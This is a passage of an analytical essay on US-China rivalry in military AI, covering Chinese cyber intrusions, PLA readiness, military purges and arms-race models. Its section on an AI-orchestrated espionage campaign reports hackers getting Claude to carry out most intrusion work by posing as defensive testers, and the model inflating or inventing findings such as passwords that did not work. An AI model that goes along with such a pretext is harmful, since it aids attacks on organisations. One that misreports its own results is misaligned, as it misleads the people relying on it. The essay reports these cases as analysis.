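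Lumen's findings also make it harder to distinguish preparation for war from espionage. The victims included defence contractors, satellite companies and universities with military ties, all of which hold information worth stealing, and the hackers used the hidden network partly to extract data. An allied advisory in April 2026 also named Volt Typhoon among the groups that use hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). The argument that the group is pre-positioning for war is therefore strongest for the utilities, while at a satellite company it may be spying, preparing for war or both.

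### Salt Typhoon and hackers for hire

Salt Typhoon, the group usually contrasted with Volt Typhoon, broke into major telephone and internet companies. Western officials mainly describe its work as espionage. Silent Push, a security company, links it to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, and to spying in more than 80 countries. According to MeriTalk, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence described Volt Typhoon in its 2025 threat assessment as a campaign to prepare attacks and listed the telecommunications intrusions separately.

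Espionage is enough to explain why hackers would break into a telephone company's network, which carries information such as who called whom. But an intruder with deep access might also be able to cut off service. In August 2025, CISA and its partners warned about Chinese hackers who feed a "global espionage" system. They described a campaign for long-term access to critical infrastructure, which a saboteur would also need. The labels "espionage" and "sabotage" describe how each hacking group has behaved so far, and a government at war could give either group new orders.

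Chinese contractors blur the line further. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to a hacking operation run by a company in Nanjing. Its clients included both the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, according to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. The operation had targeted federal agencies, banks, hospitals and utilities. One contractor can give intelligence agencies and the military the same tools, and perhaps the same access, although the published evidence does not show what each client received. China's embassy said it was unfamiliar with the details and that Beijing opposes all cyberattacks.

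### How much damage officials expect

ODNI's March 2026 assessment calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks and says that its pre-positioning continues. ODNI expects that Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. That is far milder than Gallagher's comparison to bombs on bridges suggests. Even recoverable disruption could matter a great deal if the first weeks decided the war, because ships and troops might arrive too late to help.

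BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) criticizes the US intelligence assessment for naming neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, also complain that it hedges on specific current operations. The underlying judgment has not softened, however. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, said the same month that hackers had probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and were lying in wait. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, reports that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid.

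### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The 2024 advisory describes Volt Typhoon's hackers typing commands by hand, but ordinary automation already handles much of the searching. The Nanjing company's scanner processed more than two million tasks on one day in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. AI can take over work that used to need a skilled person. It can find unknown software flaws faster and do enough of the routine work of an intrusion for one team to handle more targets. It can also help defenders write and test repairs.

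The best-documented Chinese case is from September 2025, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected hackers using its coding tool against about 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as security staff running defensive tests. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

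That share says something about scale. If a model does a fraction $s$ of the work on each target, and the people's part stays the same, a team can handle

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as many targets as before. This gives five times as many at 80% and ten at 90%. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. If the 10 to 20% of effort that Anthropic attributes to people leaves out some of this checking, the gain is smaller. At the 90% figure, extra checking equal to a tenth of the original work would halve it, from ten times to five.

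Security specialists, including Dan Tentler, doubted the account, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Caution is reasonable because Anthropic does not explain how it measured "tactical work", and a model that sends thousands of trivial requests would score highly on a simple count. The company also published no technical traces from the victims' networks that outsiders could check, and it sells the model whose abilities it was describing. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. But Anthropic volunteered the low success rate and the fabrications, which a company wanting only to advertise would have left out.

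Later operations follow the same pattern, so the exact percentage matters less now. Anthropic's next major threat report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* says that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the operations in that report, and that people often supervised. According to CyberScoop (2026), Anthropic also concluded that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

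The 2025 campaign was espionage, judging by its targets and the data the hackers took. But Anthropic found signs that the hackers had passed lasting access to other teams, whose purpose is unknown.

### Mythos and the National Security Agency

The United States is exploring the same technology, with a stronger model. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. The model had found more than 10,000 flaws in systems believed to be highly secure, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026). About 40 organizations received access, and most of those whose use is known used it to search their own systems for weaknesses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was one of the organizations with access, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was in a dispute with Anthropic and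 had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, citing reporting by the *New York Times*, says the NSA uses Mythos to test American military networks so that their operators can repair them. The agency also uses the model to search for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and has been testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected ones. A former senior official quoted in the article compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

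The *Financial Times* went further and reported that the NSA was already using the model for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It is unclear whether those engineers take part in live operations. Nobody has published evidence that the NSA has used Mythos to enter a particular Chinese network. That absence proves little, because American companies and agencies, which publish what they find in American networks, have no reason to publish what the NSA does in Chinese ones.

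A Chinese analyst could apply the same reasoning to the NSA that American officials apply to Volt Typhoon. Finding a weakness in a foreign military network is useful for both spying and wartime disruption, and China cannot tell from outside which the Americans intend. Haugh told CBS that attacking basic civilian services goes against how the US military would choose targets. If that is true in practice, the two countries differ in what they are prepared to disrupt, but both have reason to seek access before a war.

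### Whether repair or intrusion gains more

ODNI's director told the Senate in March 2026 that AI would make both attackers and defenders faster (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). ODNI takes no position on which side will benefit more. That probably depends on how quickly a network's owner installs security patches.

A software patch protects customers only once they install it, but hackers can study it as soon as it is released and work out the flaw it fixes. Lee says a group working with Volt Typhoon does this within 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. At that speed, a utility that takes a year to install a patch, as Littleton did, is exposed for 363 days. If AI let the hackers strike immediately, its exposure would grow only to 365 days. If AI or outside help let the utility install patches within a week, its exposure would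 fall to five days. For a well-run company that installs patches in three days, immediate attacks would triple the exposure, from one day to three.

Faster intrusion therefore does the most harm to organizations that already fix flaws quickly. Slow organizations would benefit most from faster repair but are the least likely to get it. Fitzsimmons worries about small rural utilities that supply military bases and have one person working on IT. A model that reports thousands of flaws only lengthens that person's list of repairs unless someone else installs them.

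Defenders have a clearer advantage with flaws that nobody has yet disclosed. Lumen linked Volt Typhoon to at least four of these. If software makers use models like Mythos to find such flaws first, they can fix them before hackers learn of them. The head start may be short, because Anthropic expected in mid-2026 that a comparable competitor would be widely available within a year, according to CPO Magazine. The NSA's two uses of the model also conflict where American and Chinese networks run the same software, because keeping a flaw secret for offence leaves American networks exposed too, while reporting it to the software's maker protects both countries.

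Fixing software flaws better would do less to stop hackers who are already inside a network. A hacker with a valid password no longer needs the flaw that let them in, and Haugh says that removing an intruder takes much more effort than keeping one out. In the near term, AI therefore probably helps defenders more at large software companies and well-staffed agencies, and intruders more at small utilities. Access to small utilities may be enough for a country preparing for war.

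## Whether the preparation amounts to readiness or an intention to fight

Hacked utilities, purchasing records and drone tests are all evidence of preparation. Some American commentators go further and expect China to fight, and perhaps win, a war with AI. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Chinese doctrine calls for war fought with AI.
2. The PLA's money and tests follow the doctrine.
3. The resulting systems will work in combat.
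4. China's leaders mean to use them, most likely against Taiwan.

There is good evidence for China's doctrine and spending on military AI. Claims about how its army would perform in combat, or whether China intends to fight, need separate evidence, because an army can prepare seriously and still be unready, and even a ready army may never get the order to attack.

### What might fail in combat

PLA units in several regions have described using AI to manage supplies, and there are many reports of its use in teaching and simulated training. Wang and colleagues found concepts for faster combat decisions and cooperation between machines, but no applications in use. Their search ended in July 2025, and swarm tests in 2026 have filled part of the gap. The PLA was quick to show its swarms on television, so the lack of any similar report about AI in command posts is mild evidence that little there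 is ready, although armies also hide weapons that work.

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* describes war games and predictive models as the PLA's substitute for combat experience. A simulation contains only the surprises its designers thought of, so an officer can learn to win by exploiting habits of the program that no real enemy has. The Indian Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* adds that AI may mask weaknesses in training and campaign design.

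The importance of China's inexperience in war is easy to exaggerate, though. A Chinese soldier who was 20 in 1979 is now 67, and what he learned in the hills of Vietnam would be of little use in a missile war at sea. American forces haven't fought an equally equipped navy since 1945, but they do have practice using AI to help find real targets, most recently in Iran.

A shortage of data may matter more. PLA researchers cited in RAND's study say they lack undersea recordings and examples of complex air combat. They propose collecting more data in exercises, generating artificial data, and designing models that learn from few examples. Suppose a sonar network picks up 10,000 sounds a day, one of them from an American submarine. If the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sounds, it raises about 100 false alarms. If unfamiliar waters push that error rate to 5%, it raises about 500, and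 the navy runs out of ships and aircraft to check them.

Chinese specialists have complained about data for years. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) examined 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. The articles also raised concerns about sensors, weak testing, insecure networks, attacks on communications and AI too unreliable to trust. Only 20 of them came from people affiliated with the PLA. Bresnick counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but some recommendations will reflect an ordinary wish for improvement rather than a defect.

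Nearly all of those articles predate ChatGPT. The PLA can now buy good software for recognizing images, translating and writing code, and it has created a force to run its networks. But the articles from 2024 and 2025 repeat the complaints about data and trust, so better models have not removed them. Bresnick notes that the US military struggles with several of the same problems, so they don't by themselves put China behind.

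Joint command is harder to acquire than equipment. A strike on a moving ship might need a satellite from one force, a drone from another and a missile from a third. According to Wang and colleagues, intelligence systems for different domains still work in isolation, and commanders lack the full picture. If two services record the same ship in different formats, software may count two ships and waste a missile, or it may treat two ships as one and miss the second. Someone then has to notice the error and improvise, which the PLA's top-down command style discourages.

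An enemy can also cause such mistakes on purpose. PLA writers fear fake signals, and the RAND study also records their worries about hidden backdoors, attacks on computing centres and power plants, and errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. A decoy that imitates a destroyer's radar might fool the software, and a sailor with binoculars could correct the mistake. But the PLA wants AI largely to save time, and the faster its kill chain runs, the more it depends on software being right without such checks.

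### The purges

The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022. By November 2026 only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin remained, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). The defence ministry announced in January that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, and the party expelled both in September. Zhang Youxia was one of the few senior generals who had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam. Zhang Shengmin, who remains on the commission, spent much of his career inspecting officers for corruption and disloyalty.

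The removals extend far below the commission. At the start of 2023, at least 30 generals and admirals ran the PLA's specialized departments and regional commands. A *New York Times* analysis, republished in Business Standard's *China's disappearing generals show Xi Jinping's deepening grip on military* (2026), found that nearly all had since been expelled or had disappeared, along with many of their replacements. It identified only seven generals who still seemed active. In late October a party meeting confirmed 33 expulsions. Neil Thomas, who studies Chinese politics, put attendance at 74%, the lowest since Mao's era, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

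Some of these cases bear directly on AI. Zee News' *Xi purges Chinas top generals, including Galwan commander* reports that Ju Qiansheng, who once commanded the force that ran space, cyber and electronic warfare, lost his seat in the national legislature in August. The same month, a court sentenced a former deputy head of the defence industry regulator to ten years in prison for taking more than 55 million yuan in bribes. When bribes decide who wins a contract, the purchase of equipment is poor evidence that it works.

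Purges may do more damage by making officers afraid than by leaving posts empty. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that Chinese officers already filter reports to please their superiors, and that models trained on those reports would produce overly optimistic forecasts. If a report passes through five levels of command and each leaves out a tenth of the bad news it receives, only about 59% of the bad news ($0.9^5$) reaches the top. A purge gives every level a reason to leave out more. Software that reads sensors directly could bypass some of this filtering, which is part of its appeal to leaders who distrust their officers. But officers would still choose which exercises to record and what to count as a success.

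The purges have not stopped the PLA from operating. The party expelled the commander responsible for Taiwan in October 2025, and two months later the PLA held live-fire drills that simulated a blockade of the island's main ports. Taiwan counted almost 90 aircraft and about 30 ships on the first day, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026). However, drills are scripted, so they don't test how new commanders would act if their plans failed in a war.

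Thomas expects the purge to make the threat to Taiwan "weaker in the short term but stronger in the long term", according to Newsmax's *Xi's Historic Military Purge Jolts PLA, Reshapes Taiwan Calculus* (2026). *PLA Daily* also admits to short-term pain and promises a stronger army. The short-term damage is well documented, but the long-term gain depends on whether Xi chooses replacements for competence or mainly for loyalty, which it is too early to know. Likely new regional commanders appeared at the October meeting, but China had not announced their appointments and some may be temporary, according to UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*.

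### What failed experiments can teach

A list of obstacles describes an army at one moment, and the PLA is trying to learn its way past them. Its many small, short contracts let it fail cheaply. If each project succeeds with probability $p$ and the projects are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 20 projects each have a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. The failures also help identify which suppliers, sensors and methods to drop.

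The weak point is the assumption that the 20 projects succeed or fail independently. If they all lack realistic data on American submarines, they may all fail for that reason. With a 50% chance of such a shared obstacle, the chance that at least one project succeeds falls to 44%. The army also learns from a failure only if someone reports it honestly, and officers who fear investigation may report a failed trial as a success.

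Cheap experiments should therefore improve things that the PLA can test by itself, such as sorting satellite images, managing supplies and flying drones in formation. They will help less with joint command against an enemy who is jamming signals, using deception and shooting back. The PLA can probably use AI well for the first kind of task now, but nobody has shown that it can use AI to run a campaign. It may not need to if a few good tools speed up a force that is already large and close to Taiwan.

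### The 2027 goal

The PLA's publicly stated goal for 2027 concerns modernization and does not mention Taiwan. American officials linked the date to Taiwan. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told senators that the threat to Taiwan could become real within six years. The Takshashila Institution's *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* (2026) points out that he was also asking for much more money for the region.

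William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but this did not mean he had decided to invade "in 2027 or any other year". Many policymakers treated the date as a deadline anyway, according to the John Quincy Adams Society (2026), which favours a more restrained American foreign policy.

The Pentagon said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan" to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the first is about China's ability to fight and the second is about its plans. The agencies also said that Chinese officials believe a landing on Taiwan would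 carry a high risk of failure, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) reports.

The next few years could be dangerous even without an order to attack Taiwan by a given date. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called the next 24 months critical. According to UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026), the commission expects Xi to have stronger forces by 2028 but less confidence in political and economic pressure, particularly if Taiwan's elections go badly for Beijing. That combination could tempt him to try a quarantine or blockade.

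### Three explanations for the build-up

One explanation is that China is preparing to take Taiwan. AI would help the PLA paralyse the island's defences and American command networks before a coalition could respond. The PLA has also built ships for a landing, including four large Type 075 amphibious ships since 2018. Each carries 800 troops, so the four could land 3,200 in one trip, far too few to conquer Taiwan. But China also has other landing ships and many civilian ferries.

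Another possibility is that China mainly wants to keep the United States out. The PLA could do that without defeating the US Navy if it convinced a president that the United States would lose too many ships and lives by helping Taiwan. Cheap drones and fast targeting make that threat more credible. This aim overlaps with preparing an invasion, because an invader would also want the Americans to stay away. Chinese vocabulary does not clearly separate deterrence from coercion either. *Weishe*, the usual word for deterrence, does not exactly match the English term, according to *Understanding Weishe* (2025), published by the US Marine Corps University. Chinese strategists also use it for pressure that forces an opponent to do something, such as accept unification.

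Patrick Cronin and Pinshan Lai, of the Hudson Institute, think China's overriding aim is to avoid fighting the United States at all. In an article for *The Diplomat*, summarized by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, they argue that military AI serves a wider programme of national resilience, in which China protects its supply chains from sanctions, upgrades its industry and shapes global standards, with the PLA as "strategic insurance". Paradoxically, they argue, the stronger and more secure China becomes, the better it could fight a fast war, but the more it would lose by starting one.

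Their account explains China's civilian investment in AI better than the other two. It is less convincing about the hacking of Guam's utilities or submarine-recognition software, which have narrower military uses. China would also want protection from sanctions before an invasion.

China may well be doing all three. The evidence fits a government that wants the option of taking Taiwan by force, hopes that the option will frighten others into giving way, and has not decided to use it. In World Journal's *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限*, a report on an Asia Society study of 1 December 2026, David Finkelstein, a retired US Army officer, gives six possible reasons why China has not attacked:

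- It still prefers peaceful unification.
- It thinks time is on its side.
- It believes its present pressure is working.
- It fears the political consequences of defeat.
- It doubts how well the PLA would fight.
- The United States might intervene.

Better military AI could weaken the last two reasons and perhaps reduce the fear of defeat, but it would do little to change the first three, which depend largely on politics in Taiwan. Lyle Morris, also of the Asia Society, notes that China sent dozens of coast guard ships into waters east of Taiwan in the summer of 2026 to assert its jurisdiction there. This suggests that Beijing still expects results from pressure short of war.

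### Evidence that could separate the explanations

An observation helps to choose between two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation if China has decided to invade})}{P(\text{observation if it has not})}$$

China would build drone swarms whether or not it intended to fight, so a new swarm should barely change an analyst's estimate of the chance of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of an invasion within a year at 5%, and China then takes over hundreds of civilian ferries. The analyst expects this in 80% of years that end in an invasion and in 10% of other years, when it happens for exercises. The takeover is therefore eight times as likely in an invasion year, and the estimate rises from 5% to about 30%.

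Total spending is almost as poor a guide to China's intentions as the swarms are. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, against $152 billion for the United States, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute says this exaggerates the threat. Even if the estimate is right, the money could pay for either an invasion or deterrence.

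More specific signs would be useful:

| Explanation | Would make it more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to take Taiwan | Many more landing craft; blood and ammunition stocks near the strait; targeting software trained on Taiwan's ports and beaches | Landing forces stop growing while other AI spending rises |
| Deterring US intervention | Public tests against mock American ships and bases; warnings timed to decisions in Washington | China conceals its best anti-ship systems to preserve surprise |
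| National resilience | Investment in chips, electricity and supply chains continues after tension over Taiwan falls | Money moves from industry to weapons |

Exercises can indicate readiness as well as intention. According to Wang and colleagues, the best way for the PLA to get the data its models lack is to use the models in exercises or in war. If the PLA began using AI command software in large, unscripted joint exercises with jamming, that would be better evidence of readiness than a parade.

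### Why armies prepare for wars they may never start

In 1930 the US Army and Navy finished War Plan Red, for a war with Britain that would have included an invasion of Canada. No American leader intended to start that war. Staff officers write such plans in advance because a government in a crisis wants choices, and a good plan takes more than a week to produce.

China's build-up is better evidence of its priorities than a secret plan would be, because amphibious ships are expensive and plans are not. But ships and trained officers take years to produce, so a leader who wants the option of force in 2030 has to start preparing them well before deciding whether to use it. A leader who only wants to deter others has to make many of the same preparations. Taiwan and the United States cannot tell which aim China has, so they arm themselves in response, a pattern that scholars call the security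 dilemma.

The ability to fight can also affect the decision to fight. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology have warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action abroad by a "hegemonic country", meaning the United States. The same reasoning applies to China. If drones take most of the losses in the first days of a blockade, Xi has less to fear from ordering one.

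That order depends on how ready Xi believes the PLA is, and he could be wrong. Doubts about the PLA are probably part of what holds him back. Officers afraid to report bad news and software that overstates the PLA's readiness could remove those doubts without fixing the underlying problems, and China might then start a war with systems that do not work.

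## What an infinite race is, and whether this is an arms race

Many Americans describe the US-Chinese rivalry in military AI as a race. They disagree about whether it has a finish line, which affects how much a lead is worth and what a country should risk to get one.

### Where the phrase came from

Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, spoke of an "infinite race" with China at a Washington conference in spring 2024. According to The Washington Times (2024), he first asked Americans to stop using the word "race", because it implies an endpoint and a gold medal. He was talking about biotechnology, space, quantum technology and telecommunications as well as AI. He expected the next war to be mainly a contest of software.

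Jensen Huang used the same phrase on 30 April 2025. He heads Nvidia, which makes most of the chips behind recent advances in AI. Huang told reporters that China was "not behind" and that China and the United States were very close in a long, "infinite race", according to Newsio's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘not behind’ in AI* (2025).

Huang meant AI as an industry and said nothing about weapons. He also had a commercial interest in the subject. Cove's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI* reports that the Trump administration had restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that month, costing the company $5.5 billion. If nobody can ever win, cutting off a rival's chips looks less useful, and selling to both sides looks less harmful. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his description wrong, and he didn't depend on that description. In November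 2025 he said "China is going to win the AI race", according to Legal60's *China will beat US in AI race*, and he still wanted America to win over developers worldwide.

The phrase "infinite race" means something different in war than in business. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes an arms race from a "platform race", in which competitors try to get others to build on their technology, and calls only the platform race an "infinite game". Several companies can prosper in such a game, but China and the United States could not both get what they wanted if they fought over Taiwan.

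*US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 *New York Times* report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, nevertheless described the competition over weapons in similar terms, as a "grinding innovation race without any obvious endpoint".

### The race with a winner

President Trump, by contrast, describes AI as a contest that can be won. "Whoever wins AI, whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligent wins," he told the United Nations in September 2026, according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. "SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's preferred term for AI in general, so he was not necessarily predicting machines that outthink people.

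Trump has used this idea to argue against restraint. He told the UN that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Before his September summit with Xi, he responded to technology leaders' calls to slow development by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that in November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he still opposed "globalist regulation" in any form.

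In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch call the two kinds of contest definite and indefinite. In a definite race, such as a marathon, the order at the halfway point hardly matters and the result is permanent. In an indefinite race, relative position always matters, and a country that falls behind can catch up.

The two kinds of race call for different attitudes to risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping some safety tests saves three months on a new weapon and carries a 5% chance of a serious accident. If that weapon would decide the race for good, a government might accept the gamble. But if the race continues and the government has to take the same shortcut for each of ten generations of weapons, the chance of at least one serious accident rises to about 40%. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment",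 alignment meaning that an AI system does what its makers intend.

Prasad and Welch see no finish line, but they still want the United States to stay ahead at every moment. They fear that if China caught up and expected its position to get worse, Xi might decide to act against Taiwan while he could.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) draw the opposite conclusion. They say the United States could win permanently only by conquering China, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or by frightening it into lasting submission. Otherwise, they argue, the United States will lose its lead as knowledge spreads. Their example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the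 approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept some leads for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both require factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to acquire. They also consider AI that improves itself, which could turn a small lead into a large one. But they expect shortages of chips and electricity to slow such a system, and rivals to catch up once their own models start improving themselves.

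This is the weakest part of their argument. Even a lead of a few months could be decisive if the country holding it could do something irreversible in that time. For Trump's view to be right, one side's AI would have to improve fast enough to disable the other side's forces, including its nuclear weapons, before the other side caught up. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear weapons are not on networks that a hacker could reach. Nobody can rule out such a breakthrough, but it is a specific prediction, and calling the competition a "race" is not evidence for it.

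### Richardson's model

Whether a race has an end is a separate matter from whether it is an arms race, in which each side arms largely in response to the other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the classic model of one:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two countries' arms, measured below as yearly spending in billions of dollars, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which that spending changes. The numbers $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, while $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the cost of its own weapons holds it back. The terms $g$ and $h$ stand for reasons to arm that are unrelated to the rival's current forces, such as an old grievance or an ambition.

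Spending levels off if $ab$ is greater than $kl$, meaning restraint outweighs reaction. If $kl$ is greater, and both countries have reasons of their own to arm, spending grows without limit.

Take two identical countries with $a = b = 0.5$ and $g = h = 10$. If the other did not exist, each would settle at $g/a$, or $20 billion a year. Let both start there and then begin to react to each other. With a mild reaction, $k = l = 0.3$, restraint wins (0.25 against 0.09), and each country's spending approaches

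$$\frac{kh + bg}{ab - kl} = \frac{3 + 5}{0.25 - 0.09} = 50$$

With a strong reaction, $k = l = 0.6$, restraint loses (0.25 against 0.36) and there is no level at which the countries stop.

| Years | Each country's spending, mild reaction | Each country's spending, strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 5 | $39 billion | $98 billion |
| 10 | $46 billion | $226 billion |
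| 20 | $49 billion | $787 billion |

The mild case is still an arms race, since $30 billion of the final $50 billion is a response to the rival. It is also infinite, because both countries keep spending every year and neither gets ahead. An infinite race therefore need not escalate, and people who call the contest with China infinite have not yet said whether they mean one that does.

Nobody can reliably estimate $k$ and $l$ for military AI because governments classify much of the spending. The model is still useful because it focuses attention on whether one country changed its plans in response to the other.

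### The reaction to the drone parade

The best-documented case began with the wingman drones that China showed at its Victory Day parade in September 2025. Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was behind, according to Frenkel and colleagues, and pressed American companies to move faster. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026) reports that by 19 March 2026 the California company Anduril was making a similar drone, the Fury, at a new factory outside Columbus, Ohio. Production started three months early, and a defence official called this part of an effort to close the gap with China.

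That reaction was real but small. Anduril had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, so the United States would have had the drone anyway. The parade changed the timing by three months at most.

China also reacts to the United States. Its strategists treat the American military as both a rival and a model, and several of the PLA's AI projects resemble American ones. After the Iran war, *PLA Daily* urged its readers to adopt AI faster because the Americans had used it.

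Two countries can also buy the same thing at the same time without being in a race, if neither is reacting much to the other. Between 2021 and 2024 the Pentagon's AI funding request rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Fear of China probably contributed, and technology companies, some of which stood to win contracts, encouraged that fear. But AI also became far more useful in those years, and any large military would have wanted more of it. In Richardson's terms, the rise in spending may come from $g$ as much as from $k$.

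Talk of a race can make $k$ larger. Arbel and Tokson argue that when leaders describe a race, their rivals see each new investment as a threat and respond with investments of their own.

### Scharre's one per cent

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he said academics use it for unusually high defence spending driven by competition between two countries. He cited a Bloomberg estimate, then a couple of years old, that AI made up about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. "That's not even a priority," he said, and suggested that the Joint Strike Fighter was one.

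The 1% is a rough figure, because even the Pentagon did not know how much it was spending on AI. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the Pentagon's latest budget request included more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, or about 1.4% of the $901 billion US military budget. That sum can't be compared directly with Bloomberg's, because it includes aircraft and boats as well as the software that steers them, and it leaves out AI in other programmes. But both figures are small, which supports Scharre's view that AI has not pushed the United States into exceptional military spending.

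A small share of the budget is weaker evidence against an arms race in AI itself. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, and the share of public money spent on ships would be a poor measure of that race. Britain reacted so strongly that, by Winston Churchill's account, it settled on eight ships after the Admiralty had demanded six and the economists had offered four.

AI is also cheap for what it does. A few million dollars' worth of targeting software might change what a two-billion-dollar destroyer can hit. Private companies pay for most of the underlying research. CEPA, a Washington research institute, notes that profit drives these companies and that the leading ones do not build weapons. The companies' spending does not appear in the Pentagon's accounts, although the military benefits from it.

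Scharre does worry about an arms race in speed. Each side may hand more decisions to machines because it fears the other's machines will act first, even if neither side trusts the machines. He compares this to high-frequency share trading, where algorithms can set off a crash before anyone can intervene. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, but armies at war have no equivalent.

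In Richardson's model, speed could be more dangerous than spending because cost does less to restrain it. Every new battleship leaves less money for everything else, but letting software fire without waiting for an officer costs almost nothing and may even save on staff. If the restraint terms $a$ and $b$ are close to zero, even a mild reaction is enough to start a spiral. Restraint can also come from other sources, such as commanders' distrust of the software and fear of killing the wrong people. Scharre thinks American officers have this distrust, and he expects the shift to take decades.

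He had already warned, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), that countries may cut corners on testing, which spending figures would not show either, merely because they believe they are in an arms race.

### Adoption and invention

Scharre calls the rivalry a contest of adoption, which means getting a technology into routine, trusted use. He assumes that the leading American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of China's. If the US military is five years behind the American laboratories, or "maybe more like 10", that lead makes little difference to the technology its troops have. The armies that benefited from tanks and aircraft were the ones that worked out how to use them, and they were not always the first to have them.

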